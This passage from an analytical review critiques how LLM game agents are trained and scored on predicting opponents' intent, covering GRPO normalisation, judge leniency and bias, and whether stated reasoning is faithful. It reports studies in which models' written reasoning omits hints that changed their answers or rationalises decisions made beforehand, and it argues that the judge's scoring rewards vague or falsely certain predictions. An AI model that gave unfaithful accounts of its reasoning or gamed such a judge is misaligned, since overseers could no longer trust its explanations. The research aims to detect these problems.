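| Weight *ω* | Best return during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.188 | 2.150 |
| 0.2 | 2.384 | 2.367 |
| 0.3 | 2.320 | 1.812 |

At a weight of 0.3, the return came close to the best result and then fell by about a fifth. He and colleagues suggest that the model put too much emphasis on matching its partner's immediate reasoning and too little on the long-term goal. If so, a model can score better with the judge while getting worse at the game. Confirming this would require evidence that the judge's scores rose as returns fell, but the paper reports only the returns. The figures come from training curves that don't show how much results vary between runs, so the drop at 0.3 could also be due to an unlucky run.

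### Any gap counts the same

With two samples per turn, the formula for *A*<sub>judge</sub> has a side effect. Suppose the judge's average scores for the two samples are 0.70 and 0.69. The mean is 0.695, each score is 0.005 away from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.005. Dividing one by the other gives advantages of +1 and −1. Now suppose the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. (Some software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which makes the advantages ±0.71 in both cases.)

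*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states that with two samples, this normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. A gap of 0.01 therefore has the same effect on training as a gap of 0.8, and only an exact tie has no effect.

After weighting, the judge's score adds or subtracts 0.2 at any turn where the two samples differ. A correctly played card in MiniHanabi is worth 1, so a difference of 0.01 between two judge scores, which might come from the choice of a verb, can count for a fifth as much as playing a card correctly.

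This does little harm when answers are either right or wrong, because any difference between two answers is then the largest possible one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes work in which GRPO with two samples matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. This normalisation causes problems when the score is graded and noisy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyses a similar problem in systems that recommend products or content, where the reward is estimated from a limited number of people's responses. When the differences within a group are about as small as the estimation error, the normalised advantages are still full-sized, but which answers get the positive ones depends on chance.

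Random errors by the judge would partly cancel over thousands of turns, so training still pushes the model in the right direction if the judge prefers the better prediction more often than not, even in close cases. A consistent bias, such as a slight preference for predictions that use the same phrases as the target, does not cancel. Whenever two samples are otherwise equal, training pushes the model towards those phrases at full strength. The bias is likely to matter more as training goes on, because two samples from a well-trained model will both tend to be good and differ mainly in wording.

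Using more samples would reduce the problem but not remove it. With eight samples, a large gap within the group counts for more than a small one. But if seven scores are equal and one is 0.01 higher, the higher one gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. He et al. found that raising *M* to 2 improved performance, but raising it further helped little, while the computation required rose quickly.

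A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues do in their experiments. The advantages would then be ±0.005 for a gap of 0.01 and ±0.4 for a gap of 0.8. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include this version. Their unnormalised variant used the raw score, which is never negative and so nearly always pushes the model towards whatever it has just written, even when the prediction was poor. That variant's failure shows that training needs some kind of baseline, but it doesn't show that dividing by the standard deviation is necessary.

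### Replies to a move that nobody played

The next-action comparison can also score a prediction against the opponent's response to a different move. When the agent samples two versions of its turn, they can contain different moves, but the game continues from only one. He and colleagues score every sample against what the opponent did in that game.

Suppose the agent moves first in Kuhn poker with the queen. In the game, it checks and the opponent bets. In another sample for the same turn, the agent bets and predicts that the opponent will fold. That may be a very good prediction of how the opponent would respond to a bet, but the judge marks it wrong because the opponent bet in the actual game. A prediction that the opponent would bet again would have matched, even though the rules of Kuhn poker don't allow a bet in response to a bet.

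A model therefore scores well by forecasting the opponent's reply to the move the model usually makes, whatever move the current sample contains. When choosing between moves, a player most needs to foresee how the opponent would respond to each one, and this scoring works against that skill.

The problem affects only the third comparison. The opponent wrote the targets for the other two before the agent chose its move, so they are equally fair to every sample. But the forecast is a third of the score, which can easily decide the outcome. If two samples do equally well on the other comparisons, the forecast alone determines which gets +1 and which gets −1. When one sample loses marks unfairly, the other's advantage also rises, even if its forecast was poor.

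This does more damage the more often the two samples contain different moves, and He and colleagues do not report how often that happens. Different moves should be rare in positions with one obvious move and more common early in training, when the model is less settled in its choices. They chose the design to save computing time, since playing the games already takes 50% to 60% of each training step. A fairer comparison would have the opponent reply once to each sampled move, which would add one opponent turn per sample. Another option, which would take less computing time, is to leave out the third comparison whenever a sample's move differs from the one played.

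### Whether the predictions improved

He and colleagues report how well the trained model played, but not whether its predictions became more accurate. Better play does not show that predictions improved, since the model that Xie and colleagues trained on hide-and-seek also played better while its predictions stayed poor.

The paper's one full example of reasoning shows that a model can get its opponent's next move badly wrong and still describe the opponent's intent plausibly. In a game of tic-tac-toe, the model plays X and has two marks in the middle row. O has just taken a top corner instead of blocking, so the model takes the third square and wins. It then predicts that O will respond by "placing O in (1,2)", the square that X has just taken. This move is impossible because the square is full and the game is over. In the same turn, the model describes O's intent as "To complete a row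 or diagonal". That description would fit a large share of moves in the game, and a judge that can't see the board would probably give it at least partial credit.

All three training games have short lists of legal moves, so a program could easily check the predictions directly by counting how often the predicted move matched the opponent's next move, before and after training. Researchers would need to use the same recorded games both times, and could compare the results with a simple baseline, such as the opponent's most common reply in that position. The same check could work for second-order predictions, since their target is usually a specific move that the opponent wrote down.

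Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, did report accuracy. They showed models part of a game of Avalon, asked which side each player was on, and used the assigned sides to reward correct answers. During training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, where the model had to name the werewolves, its score rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. Werewolf scores improved by 15 to 36 percentage points in each of four repeated runs with different random seeds. The Avalon accuracy should also be compared with a baseline, because most players in Avalon are good and a model could get more than half of them right by calling everyone good.

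Zhang and colleagues then trained whole teams in complete games, rewarding them for reading roles and influencing votes but not for winning. In six-player Werewolf, the team's score for reading other players rose from about 0.05 to 0.70, and its win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. Because the team trained on both skills together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading from that of influence. But the players' true roles are known, so the higher reading score shows that the agents' beliefs about other players became more accurate. By contrast, a rise in Strat-Reasoner's judge scores could also come from learning to phrase a guess the way the opponent phrases its intent.

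## Whether stated intent is a sound target

Even a judge that compared sentences perfectly would measure understanding only if the target sentence were true. In a hidden-role game, the target is true because the program assigned the role. A stated intent is a language model's account of itself, yet Liang and colleagues and He and colleagues both treat it as "ground truth".

He and colleagues argue that a player's reasoning drives its moves and contains strategic information that the game's result leaves out. A bet in poker, for example, looks the same whether or not the player is bluffing. The reasoning is also private, unlike the public signals in Payne's crisis games, so the player has nobody to fool. And if the player writes its intent before it moves, the intent can't be an excuse made up afterwards.

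A model may state its intent after it has already chosen its move. Strat-Reasoner's form puts the intent just before the action, but the model fills in the form after reasoning freely, when it may already have picked its move. LLM-Hanabi's prompt asks for some reasoning before the reply, but the judge scores the rationale, which the model writes after the hint.

Keeping the text private removes one reason to write something false, but it doesn't make the text accurate. Strat-Reasoner never scores the field where a player states its own intent, so nothing in training corrects a player whose stated intents are mostly unrelated to its moves.

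### Whether the reasoning drives the choice

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for this. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer.

Models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues had used the same kinds of hint in 2025 and found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.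 The rate also depends on the kind of hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in 0% to 59% of the answers the hint had changed, depending on its kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, never exceeded 7%.

These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young found a much larger difference between models' reasoning and their final answers. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Strat-Reasoner takes the stated intent from the reasoning, whereas LLM-Hanabi takes it from the final answer, where models seem to leave out more.

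Influences that a model doesn't mention can affect its moves in games too. Gemma 4 always picked the first-listed action in Foster's experiment, and Llama 3.1 70B favoured whichever action was labelled "A". If such a model explains its move as a response to the opponent's habits, an agent that guesses this explanation is scored as fully correct, even though those habits had little or no effect on the move.

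Written reasoning does affect what models do, though. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a locked door. They combined the position from one decision with part of the reasoning from another, where the model had moved in a different direction. The model then gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the direction that matched the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the direction it had originally chosen in that position. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) swapped reasoning between two versions of a task, one with a locked file and one with the file unlocked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 cases after reasoning written for the unlocked version.

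Some parts of a model's reasoning affect its choice of move much more than others. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play four-in-a-row on a small board. They then deleted passages from the reasoning of three models and had those models choose a move again.

| What the model could still read | Moves that changed |
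|---|---|
| Everything except the closing confirmation of its choice | 0–2.1% |
| Nothing about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| Only the chosen move and its immediate consequences restored | 2.5–4.5% |
| Deeper lookahead restored as well | 2.1–3.7% |

The deeper lookahead, which covers how the opponent might reply and what would follow, had almost no effect on the choice. This is a problem for stated intent, because an intent is often a plan. If a player writes that it is taking a square to force a reply and win two moves later, that plan may have had little to do with why it took the square. The plan could still help an opponent if the player carries it out.

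The stated intent also tends to come late. Okcu and colleagues cut off the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move each time. The model typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning. When it explicitly committed to a move in the text, it did so a median of 523 tokens after its preference had settled. An intent written at the end is therefore probably a report of a decision the model has already made, so it may be accurate without having caused the move.

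Stated intent can also be a rationalisation. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and task, and the model's reasoning often justified the new decision. Someone who read only the text would have mistaken this justification for the reason behind the decision.

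Other experiments suggest that a model's written reasoning contributes to its decision when the decision is hard. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that had to decide whether to intervene and found little sign of the decision before the reasoning began. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a probe and a second model reading the text could identify DeepSeek-R1's answer as it reasoned. On easy factual questions, the probe could identify the answer long before the reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at about the same rate. If games work the same way, stated intents should be least informative about obvious moves, such as completing a line in tic-tac-toe, and more informative about difficult ones.

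The closest evidence from a game comes from *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026). In one test of Texas hold'em, the models wrote down their chance of winning, the chance they needed for a call to break even, a rule for choosing an action, and their decision. Their actions almost always matched their stated decisions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its decision in only 0.7% of cases. But about 11% of Haiku's decisions didn't follow from the rule and numbers it had just written. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the break-even chance at 16.7%. Under its rule, it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Of such departures, 99.5% were towards caution. An opponent who knew that Haiku was more cautious than its rule would therefore predict its moves better than one who knew only the rule. DeepSeek's reasoning model departed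 from its rule in only about 3% of decisions, so this problem varies a lot between models.

### One move, several intents

Even a faithful statement of intent may give only one of a move's several purposes. In the tic-tac-toe example from He and colleagues, the model playing X first writes that O may have taken the top right corner to stop X from completing a line, and later that O may be building a line of its own. Both explanations fit the board, because the corner blocks one of X's diagonals and leaves O one square short of completing the top row.

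Two correct descriptions of the same move can differ in ways that matter. Suppose X holds the top left and top middle squares, O holds the middle right square, and O takes the top right corner. This blocks X's row and gives O two squares in the right-hand column, so X must take the bottom right square or risk losing on the next move. If O writes "block the top row" and X guesses "build the right-hand column", a judge comparing the sentences would probably give a low score, even though X has noticed the threat it needs to answer. If X guessed "block the top row" instead, it would get a high score but might overlook the threat.

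Different models also give different reasons for the same choice. In Foster's version of matching pennies, Row wins a larger prize for matching on Left. Claude Haiku 5.5, playing as Column, usually said it chose Right because Right has the larger probability in equilibrium. Another model chose Right because it expected the large prize to tempt Row to play Left. Nobody could tell from the choice alone which reason a model had given. If Row seemed likely to ignore the large prize, only the second reason would favour switching to Left.

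Researchers could reduce this problem by asking players to list every purpose a move served and crediting a guess that matches any of them. Vague guesses would then be more likely to match, so researchers would need to compare the scores with the score of a stock answer.

### A bluff or a strong hand

Sometimes a player has only one intent, but the opponent can't know which it is. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) notes that equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker mix bluffs with weak hands and *value bets* with strong ones. A player who bets the king for value hopes a worse card will call, while one who bluffs with the jack hopes a better card will fold. An opponent holding the queen can't tell which kind of bet they face, but can work out how likely each is.

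Suppose the first player bets the king with probability *b*<sub>K</sub> and the jack with probability *b*<sub>J</sub>. In equilibrium it never bets the queen, because the jack would fold and the king would call, for an average loss of half a chip. Checking the queen loses only a third of a chip on average. To an opponent holding the queen, the king and the jack are equally likely before the bet, so the probability of the king after a bet is

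*k* = *b*<sub>K</sub> / (*b*<sub>K</sub> + *b*<sub>J</sub>)

As in the earlier Kuhn poker example, calling and folding with the queen are equally good when *k* is 0.75. If *k* were lower, the opponent would always call with the queen. Every bluff would then lose 2 chips, compared with 1 for checking the jack, so the first player would stop bluffing and *k* would rise to 1. If *k* were higher, the opponent would always fold the queen. A bluff would then lose only half a chip on average, so the first player would always bluff and *k* could not exceed 0.5. Neither situation is stable, so *k* must be 0.75, which means that the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. (It can also check every hand, in which case the question doesn't arise.)

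An opponent holding the queen would therefore honestly answer "75% value, 25% bluff". Suppose the first player states its intent truthfully, and the judge gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and 0.5 for the mixed answer. The last column shows the expected Brier score for the same answers (lower is better).

| Answer | Judge's score if it was value | Judge's score if it was a bluff | Expected judge's score | Expected Brier score |
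|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Value" | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| "Bluff" | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "75% value, 25% bluff" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |

The judge's scores reward false certainty, while the Brier score favours the honest answer. If the judge gives mixed answers 0.5, naming the likelier intent with certainty scores higher on average than an honest mixed answer, unless the two intents are equally likely. The 0.5 is an assumption, but it is consistent with the instructions He and colleagues gave their judge for Kuhn poker, which assign 0.3 to 0.6 to a "partially correct" prediction. Even 0.6 would be less than the 0.75 for always answering "value".

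Training would reinforce this. If Strat-Reasoner sampled one answer of "value" and one honest answer that scored equally otherwise, "value" would get an advantage of +1 in three hands out of four and −1 in the fourth, an average of +0.5. The model would therefore learn to stop expressing doubt. An agent that acted on such certainty would fold every queen to a bet, so its opponent could bluff with every jack.

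Real opponents rarely bluff at exactly the equilibrium rate. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models on games with known solutions and found that none mixed its moves as the equilibrium does, although GPT-6 Astra came close enough that an ideal opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips a deal from the difference. In *Skill Issue* (2026), a Gemma model almost never bluffed in Kuhn poker, so an opponent holding the queen could honestly say, with near certainty, that Gemma was betting for value. But Gemma also bet when it held the queen, in 42% to 63% of its opportunities, depending on the language of the prompt. Good opponents fold the jack and call with the king, so this bet is neither clearly for value nor clearly a bluff, and it's hard to say what a true statement of the intent behind it would be.

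In Kuhn poker, researchers can test an agent's beliefs without a stated intent or a judge, because they know which card the opponent held. They can ask the agent how probable each card is and grade its answer with the Brier score.

### Testing the statement against the player's own moves

Most games don't have such a convenient target, and moves alone can be too few or too ambiguous to show what an agent understands. A hand of Kuhn poker lasts at most three moves, and a Hanabi hint can mean "play this" or "keep this". In these games, even an imperfect statement of intent might add useful information. Such a statement can also reveal a goal that the rules don't imply. In ten of the replies Foster examined, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose Left as Column to raise the two players' joint earnings, usually after correctly calculating that equilibrium favours Right. An agent that assumed its opponent only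 wanted to win would have misunderstood these choices.

Researchers can test whether a stated intent adds information by checking whether it helps predict the player's own next move better than the state of the game does alone. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide a template from outside games. They had 18 models answer questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other models then predicted how each model would answer a question about a similar case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The benefit of the explanation is

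gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 100% means that the explanation makes every prediction correct, and 0% means that it doesn't help. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations contained some information about how they would behave. But explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were almost as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any sensible explanation, and only a small part was specific to the model that made the decision.

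Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders of the people at risk, the model chose to swerve.

To run this test in a game, researchers would show a predictor the position and the player's latest move, then ask it to predict that player's next move with and without the stated intent. They couldn't ask it to predict the move that the intent accompanies, because the statement often names that move, as in "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal", which He and colleagues quote. As a control, they would also need to show the predictor an intent that another model wrote for the same move in the same position. If the predictions were equally accurate with that intent, the player's own stated intent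 would be a reasonable commentary on the move but would reveal nothing particular about the player.

Existing results only come close to this test. Chen and colleagues found that the moves a model considered in its reasoning predicted its choice better than the board alone did, but those moves normally include the one it chose. Okcu and colleagues found that a model's answers to questions about the maze modestly improved predictions of when it would turn away from a good move. Both results concern a single decision, whereas a stated intent should also help predict what the player does on later turns. Neither Strat-Reasoner nor LLM-Hanabi includes such a test.

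The result would also depend on what the predictor knows without the statement. In Kuhn poker, a first player who checks may then face a bet and have to call or fold. A player who wrote that it was setting a trap will probably call, but the statement may help only by revealing that the player has the king. In that case, it would add nothing for a predictor who already knew the card. The queen offers a better test, because in equilibrium the first player sometimes calls with it and sometimes folds. If players with the queen called more often after writing that they would call than after writing that they would fold, the stated intent would contain information that neither the card nor the betting reveals.

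## How far the judge's scores can be trusted

Even if a player's stated intent is accurate, a judge's scores are useful only if predictions that match that intent score higher than those that don't. To check the judge in Strat-Reasoner, whose scores serve as a training reward, He and colleagues had other models score the same pairs of texts. They print the results for one pair, from tic-tac-toe, in which the prediction was "Prevent opponent's diagonal" and the stated intent was "placing X in (0,2) to block diagonal".

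| Evaluator | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the judge used in training) | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.90 |

He and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison is robust. It does show that the small judge is not an outlier on this pair. But the match is an easy one, since both texts are about blocking and both mention a diagonal. A judge that gave 0.9 to every pair would be useless, yet its scores would also fit this table. Detecting that fault would require a pair that doesn't match.

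Vague predictions make this a practical problem. "Prevent opponent's diagonal" would fit a block on any of the five squares that lie on a diagonal, and "block the opponent" would fit a block anywhere on the board. An agent could write "block the opponent" on every turn without looking at the position, and it would probably earn at least partial credit whenever the opponent stated a defensive purpose.

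The check also doesn't test whether evaluators rank predictions in the same order, which is what matters most for training because each turn has only two samples. Six evaluators could agree that two predictions both deserve about 0.9 and still disagree about which is better. A more relevant check would show each evaluator two predictions for the same turn and count how often the evaluators prefer the same one.

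### Predictions paired with the wrong turn

A simple control would show how much of a score depends on whether the prediction matches the stated intent. Researchers would take predictions from recorded games and have the judge score each one twice, once against the intent stated on the same turn and once against an intent from another turn, without telling it which was which. If the true pairs averaged 0.85 and the shuffled pairs 0.80, a prediction could get most of its score just by sounding plausible for the game.

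It would also help to count how often a prediction scores higher with its own intent than with the other one, with ties counting half, because averages can hide differences between individual predictions. A judge that cannot distinguish the two intents would get 50%. The control needs no new games, only a second round of judging.

The test's difficulty depends on which other turn is chosen. An intent drawn at random from another game shows how high a stock phrase can score. A harder test would use a turn with the same move but a different stated purpose, such as a corner that one player takes to block a row and another takes to build a column. Researchers could also write near misses by changing a single detail, such as "block" to "build", or by switching the players. Switching the players matters because each player calls the other "the opponent". In the pair above, "opponent's diagonal"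 could mean X's line or O's, depending on the writer's point of view, and the judge is not shown the board.

Some shuffled pairs will match by coincidence. Two unrelated tic-tac-toe turns may both aim to block the left column, and the judge would be right to score them highly. So a high score for shuffled pairs could mean that the judge is lenient or that the game offers few distinct intents. Either way, it is the score an agent can get without understanding the turn. To find out how lenient the judge is, people would have to label a sample of the shuffled pairs as real matches or mismatches.

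### Correcting for leniency

Once researchers know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true share of matches. Suppose the judge either passes or fails each prediction. It passes a share *s* of the true matches and a share *f* of the mismatches. If the true share of matches is *m*, the share that it passes overall is

*r* = *s* × *m* + *f* × (1 − *m*)

which gives

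*m* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If a judge passes 95% of true matches and 60% of mismatches, a raw pass rate of 80% means that (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 57% of the predictions were right. An agent that was always wrong would still pass 60% of the time. The next table keeps the pass rate for true matches (*s*) at 95% and the raw pass rate at 80%, and changes only the share of mismatches the judge passes.

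| Mismatches that the judge passes | True share of matches |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 75% | 25% |

The same raw score can therefore come from a good predictor or a poor one. The formula also works for graded scores if *s* is replaced by the average score for true matches and *f* by the average for mismatches. Nobody has published these averages for the judge in LLM-Hanabi. If they were 95 and 60, DeepSeek-R1's first-order score of 87.1 would mean it understood about 77% of hints, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 62.0 would mean it understood about 6%. A lenient judge can make weak models look competent and the gap between models look smaller than it is.

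A lenient judge also makes the estimate less certain. With 400 independent predictions, a raw rate of 80% has a 95% margin of about four percentage points. Dividing by 0.35 widens the margin to about 11 points, so the true share could be from 46% to 68%, even if researchers knew *s* and *f* exactly.

Using one correction for every model can also give the wrong ranking. Suppose one agent is right on 60% of turns and writes specific predictions, so the judge passes 40% of its mistakes. Another is right on 40% of turns but writes vaguely, so the judge passes 80% of its mistakes. If the judge passes 95% of true matches for both, the first agent gets a raw score of 73% and the second gets 86%. Researchers would need to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model, and again after training if training changes how the model writes.

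### Sound rankings from unreliable scores

The best available measurements come from judges doing other tasks with text from games. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) added a third side to the game, a Jester who wins by being voted out. One model played all ten roles in each game. In half of the games, the Jester wrote down lessons for future games, for a total of 141 from three models.

A program used word patterns to sort the lessons by order of theory of mind. It classed a plain instruction as first-order and a lesson about how others would perceive the Jester as second-order. Third-order lessons contrasted two impressions, such as looking like a werewolf without looking like a villager. Mittal then gave two LLM judges the same definitions. The table shows how many lessons each labeller called third-order.

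| Source of the lessons | Program | DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (42 lessons) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (52) | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (47) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three labellers ranked the models in the same order, but the judges agreed with the program on individual lessons no more often than chance would predict. Mittal measured this agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if each labeller assigned its labels at random. Kappa was −0.005 for the DeepSeek judge and −0.054 for the Llama judge.

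The program is a doubtful standard, so the low kappa doesn't show that the judges were wrong. Mittal prints seven example lessons with their orders, but the published word patterns give a different order for four of them. For example, one lesson listed as first-order mentions players' "reactions", which the patterns treat as second-order. Mittal says the judges and the program disagree because the judges count any awareness of an audience as at least second-order, while the program looks for particular words. The matching rankings are some evidence that all three labellers detect a real difference between the models. However, with only three models, a random ranking would match the program's one time in six.

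Judges do better when a game has a clear result. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games and asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate every player on seven scales, including believability, secret-keeping and achievement of the player's goal. In 92.5% of 15,501 pairs of players who finished the same competitive game with different results, the player with the better result had the higher average rating, with tied ratings counting as half.

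This figure is less impressive because the judge could see the outcome in the transcript. When asked whether a player achieved its goal, it could simply read who won. Without the goal scale, agreement fell to 81.0%. Some of the remaining agreement may also come from knowing the outcome, since a judge may find the winner more believable. He, Zhou and Sap could test this by cutting off each transcript before the result. Their judge was rating social skill, so neither percentage measures how well a judge can match a guess to an intent.

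Across the ten models, however, the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Elo ratings based on results, and 0.95 without the goal scale. So a judge can disagree with the result in about one pair in five and still put the models in nearly the right order, because many errors cancel out in the average. For example, if one model's text is always better than another's and a judge picks the better text 60% of the time, a majority vote over 100 independent comparisons will favour the better model about 97% of the time.

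That is reassuring for LLM-Hanabi, which compares models by their average scores, provided the judge does not favour one model's style. It is less so for Strat-Reasoner, where a single comparison determines which of two answers the training encourages.

The measurements closest to judging intent come from murder-mystery games, in which players question one another to find a killer. In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games*, Zhong, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain the murderer's actions and motives, and had a judge compare each explanation with a reference answer. A judge also rated how naturally the models played their characters, without a reference answer. To check the scores, the researchers gave 100 samples of each task to three judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

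| | Explaining the crime | Playing a character |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between pairs of judges | 0.79–0.87 | 0.64–0.72 |
| Rank correlation of the judges' average with human scores | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Agreement was higher on the task with a reference answer, which is encouraging for comparisons with a stated intent. But the judges' scores correlated somewhat more strongly with one another than with human scores. The two kinds of correlation are not strictly comparable, but judges would be expected to show this pattern if they shared habits that people don't have. The human score and the judges' average differed by three points or more in 14% of samples on the ten-point scale for playing a character.

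Zhong and colleagues describe the judges as stable and aligned with people. That seems fair when the scores are used to compare large groups of answers, but too generous when they are used to reward individual answers. When they also used a judge's scores in training, the average mark for playing a character rose from 4.69 to 6.35 in their smaller model but fell from 7.11 to 6.82 in the larger one. The drop is small enough to be noise, but it shows that rewarding a model with a judge's scores does not guarantee a better mark later.

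### When a judge reads its own model's text

LLM judges may favour text from their own model. He, Zhou and Sap list this among the known biases of such judges, along with favouring longer answers and answers in a particular position. The bias towards their own model's text could matter in Strat-Reasoner because the judge is the untrained version of the model that writes the predictions. He and colleagues argue that keeping the judge's prompt separate from the player's reduces the risk. A separate prompt stops the judge from following the player's reasoning, but both models learned to write from the same data and may favour the same phrases.

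The harm from a judge's bias depends on how researchers use the scores. In Strat-Reasoner, both samples for a turn come from the same model, so subtracting their mean score removes any bonus the judge gives to both. Any preference for the sample that sounds more like the judge remains. When researchers compare different models, the whole bonus remains and raises the favoured model's average.

The studies here contain some indirect evidence on whether a judge favours its own reasoning, and it doesn't point to a large bias. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the written reasoning of 11 models, including its own, which it placed fifth at every level of difficulty. Because nobody knows what rank its reasoning deserved, this rules out only a bias strong enough to put it first.

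A fairer test would have two judges from different model families score texts from both families. If judges favour their own family, each will score its family's texts higher than the other judge does. The labels in Triadic Werewolf allow this comparison, and they show the reverse. The DeepSeek judge labelled 14 of DeepSeek's lessons as third-order, while the Llama judge labelled 20 of them. The Llama judge labelled none of Llama's lessons as third-order, while the DeepSeek judge labelled one. The numbers are small and the labels don't measure quality, but researchers could run the same comparison on predictions of intent.

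Models with the same habits can also agree without any favouritism. In Triadic Werewolf, each speaker reported whether its statement was deceptive, and the other players judged the same statement. When GPT-4.1 players were at least 95% confident that a statement was deceptive, the speaker also reported it as deceptive in virtually all of 911 cases. Mittal suggests treating these judgements as "essentially ground truth". But the speaker and the other players were copies of one model using the same definitions of deception, so they could share a mistaken idea of what counts as deceptive. Strat-Reasoner has a similar weakness, since the guess, the target and the score all come from versions of Qwen3-4B.

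### Giving the judge less to decide

One remedy is to have the judge extract what a player wrote and leave the scoring to a program. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) did this with four games in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. In one, two players each choose a whole number from 50 to 70 and earn that many points. A player earns 24 extra points for choosing exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. A player who ignores the opponent picks 70. The best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on.

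The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read a player's reasoning and extracted the number the player expected from its opponent. The judge did not see the description of the opponent, the correct answer or the player's move. A program then checked whether the move was a best response to the extracted number. A player that expects 60 and plays 58 will pass even if it explains itself badly. The judge can still misread the text, and Zhang and Sarkar name their reliance on a single judge as a limitation. But a person can check an extracted number much faster than a similarity score.

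The same approach could work for stated intents. In tic-tac-toe, a judge could identify whether a text describes blocking or building, whose line it concerns and which line. A program would then compare the answers for the prediction and the stated intent. The prediction "Block the opponent" would leave the last answer blank, so it could no longer earn the same credit as one that named the line. However, researchers would have to choose the questions in advance, and a fixed list would miss any intent they had not anticipated.

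A program's scores are also only as good as its scoring rule. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's tests, players received no description of the opponent but could see 30 of its past moves. The deepest opponent in the game above chose 52 only about 76% of the time even when its play was least random, according to the study's sampling formula. The program counted 50 as the only correct reply because 50 is the best response to 52. In 64 of 80 trials, the models played 70, although their reasoning had identified the opponent almost exactly. Against the opponent's mixture of moves, 50 earns an average of 68.3 points, while 70 always earns at least 70. The models may therefore have been right to play 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back on a default. A score based on expected payoff would have given them credit for it.

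In M3-Bench, a program scores players' actions in 24 games, and a judge assigns each message to one of 15 types of social act. Formulas then turn these labels into measures of communication. Labels are easier to check than overall marks, because people can label the same messages and see which types the judge confuses.

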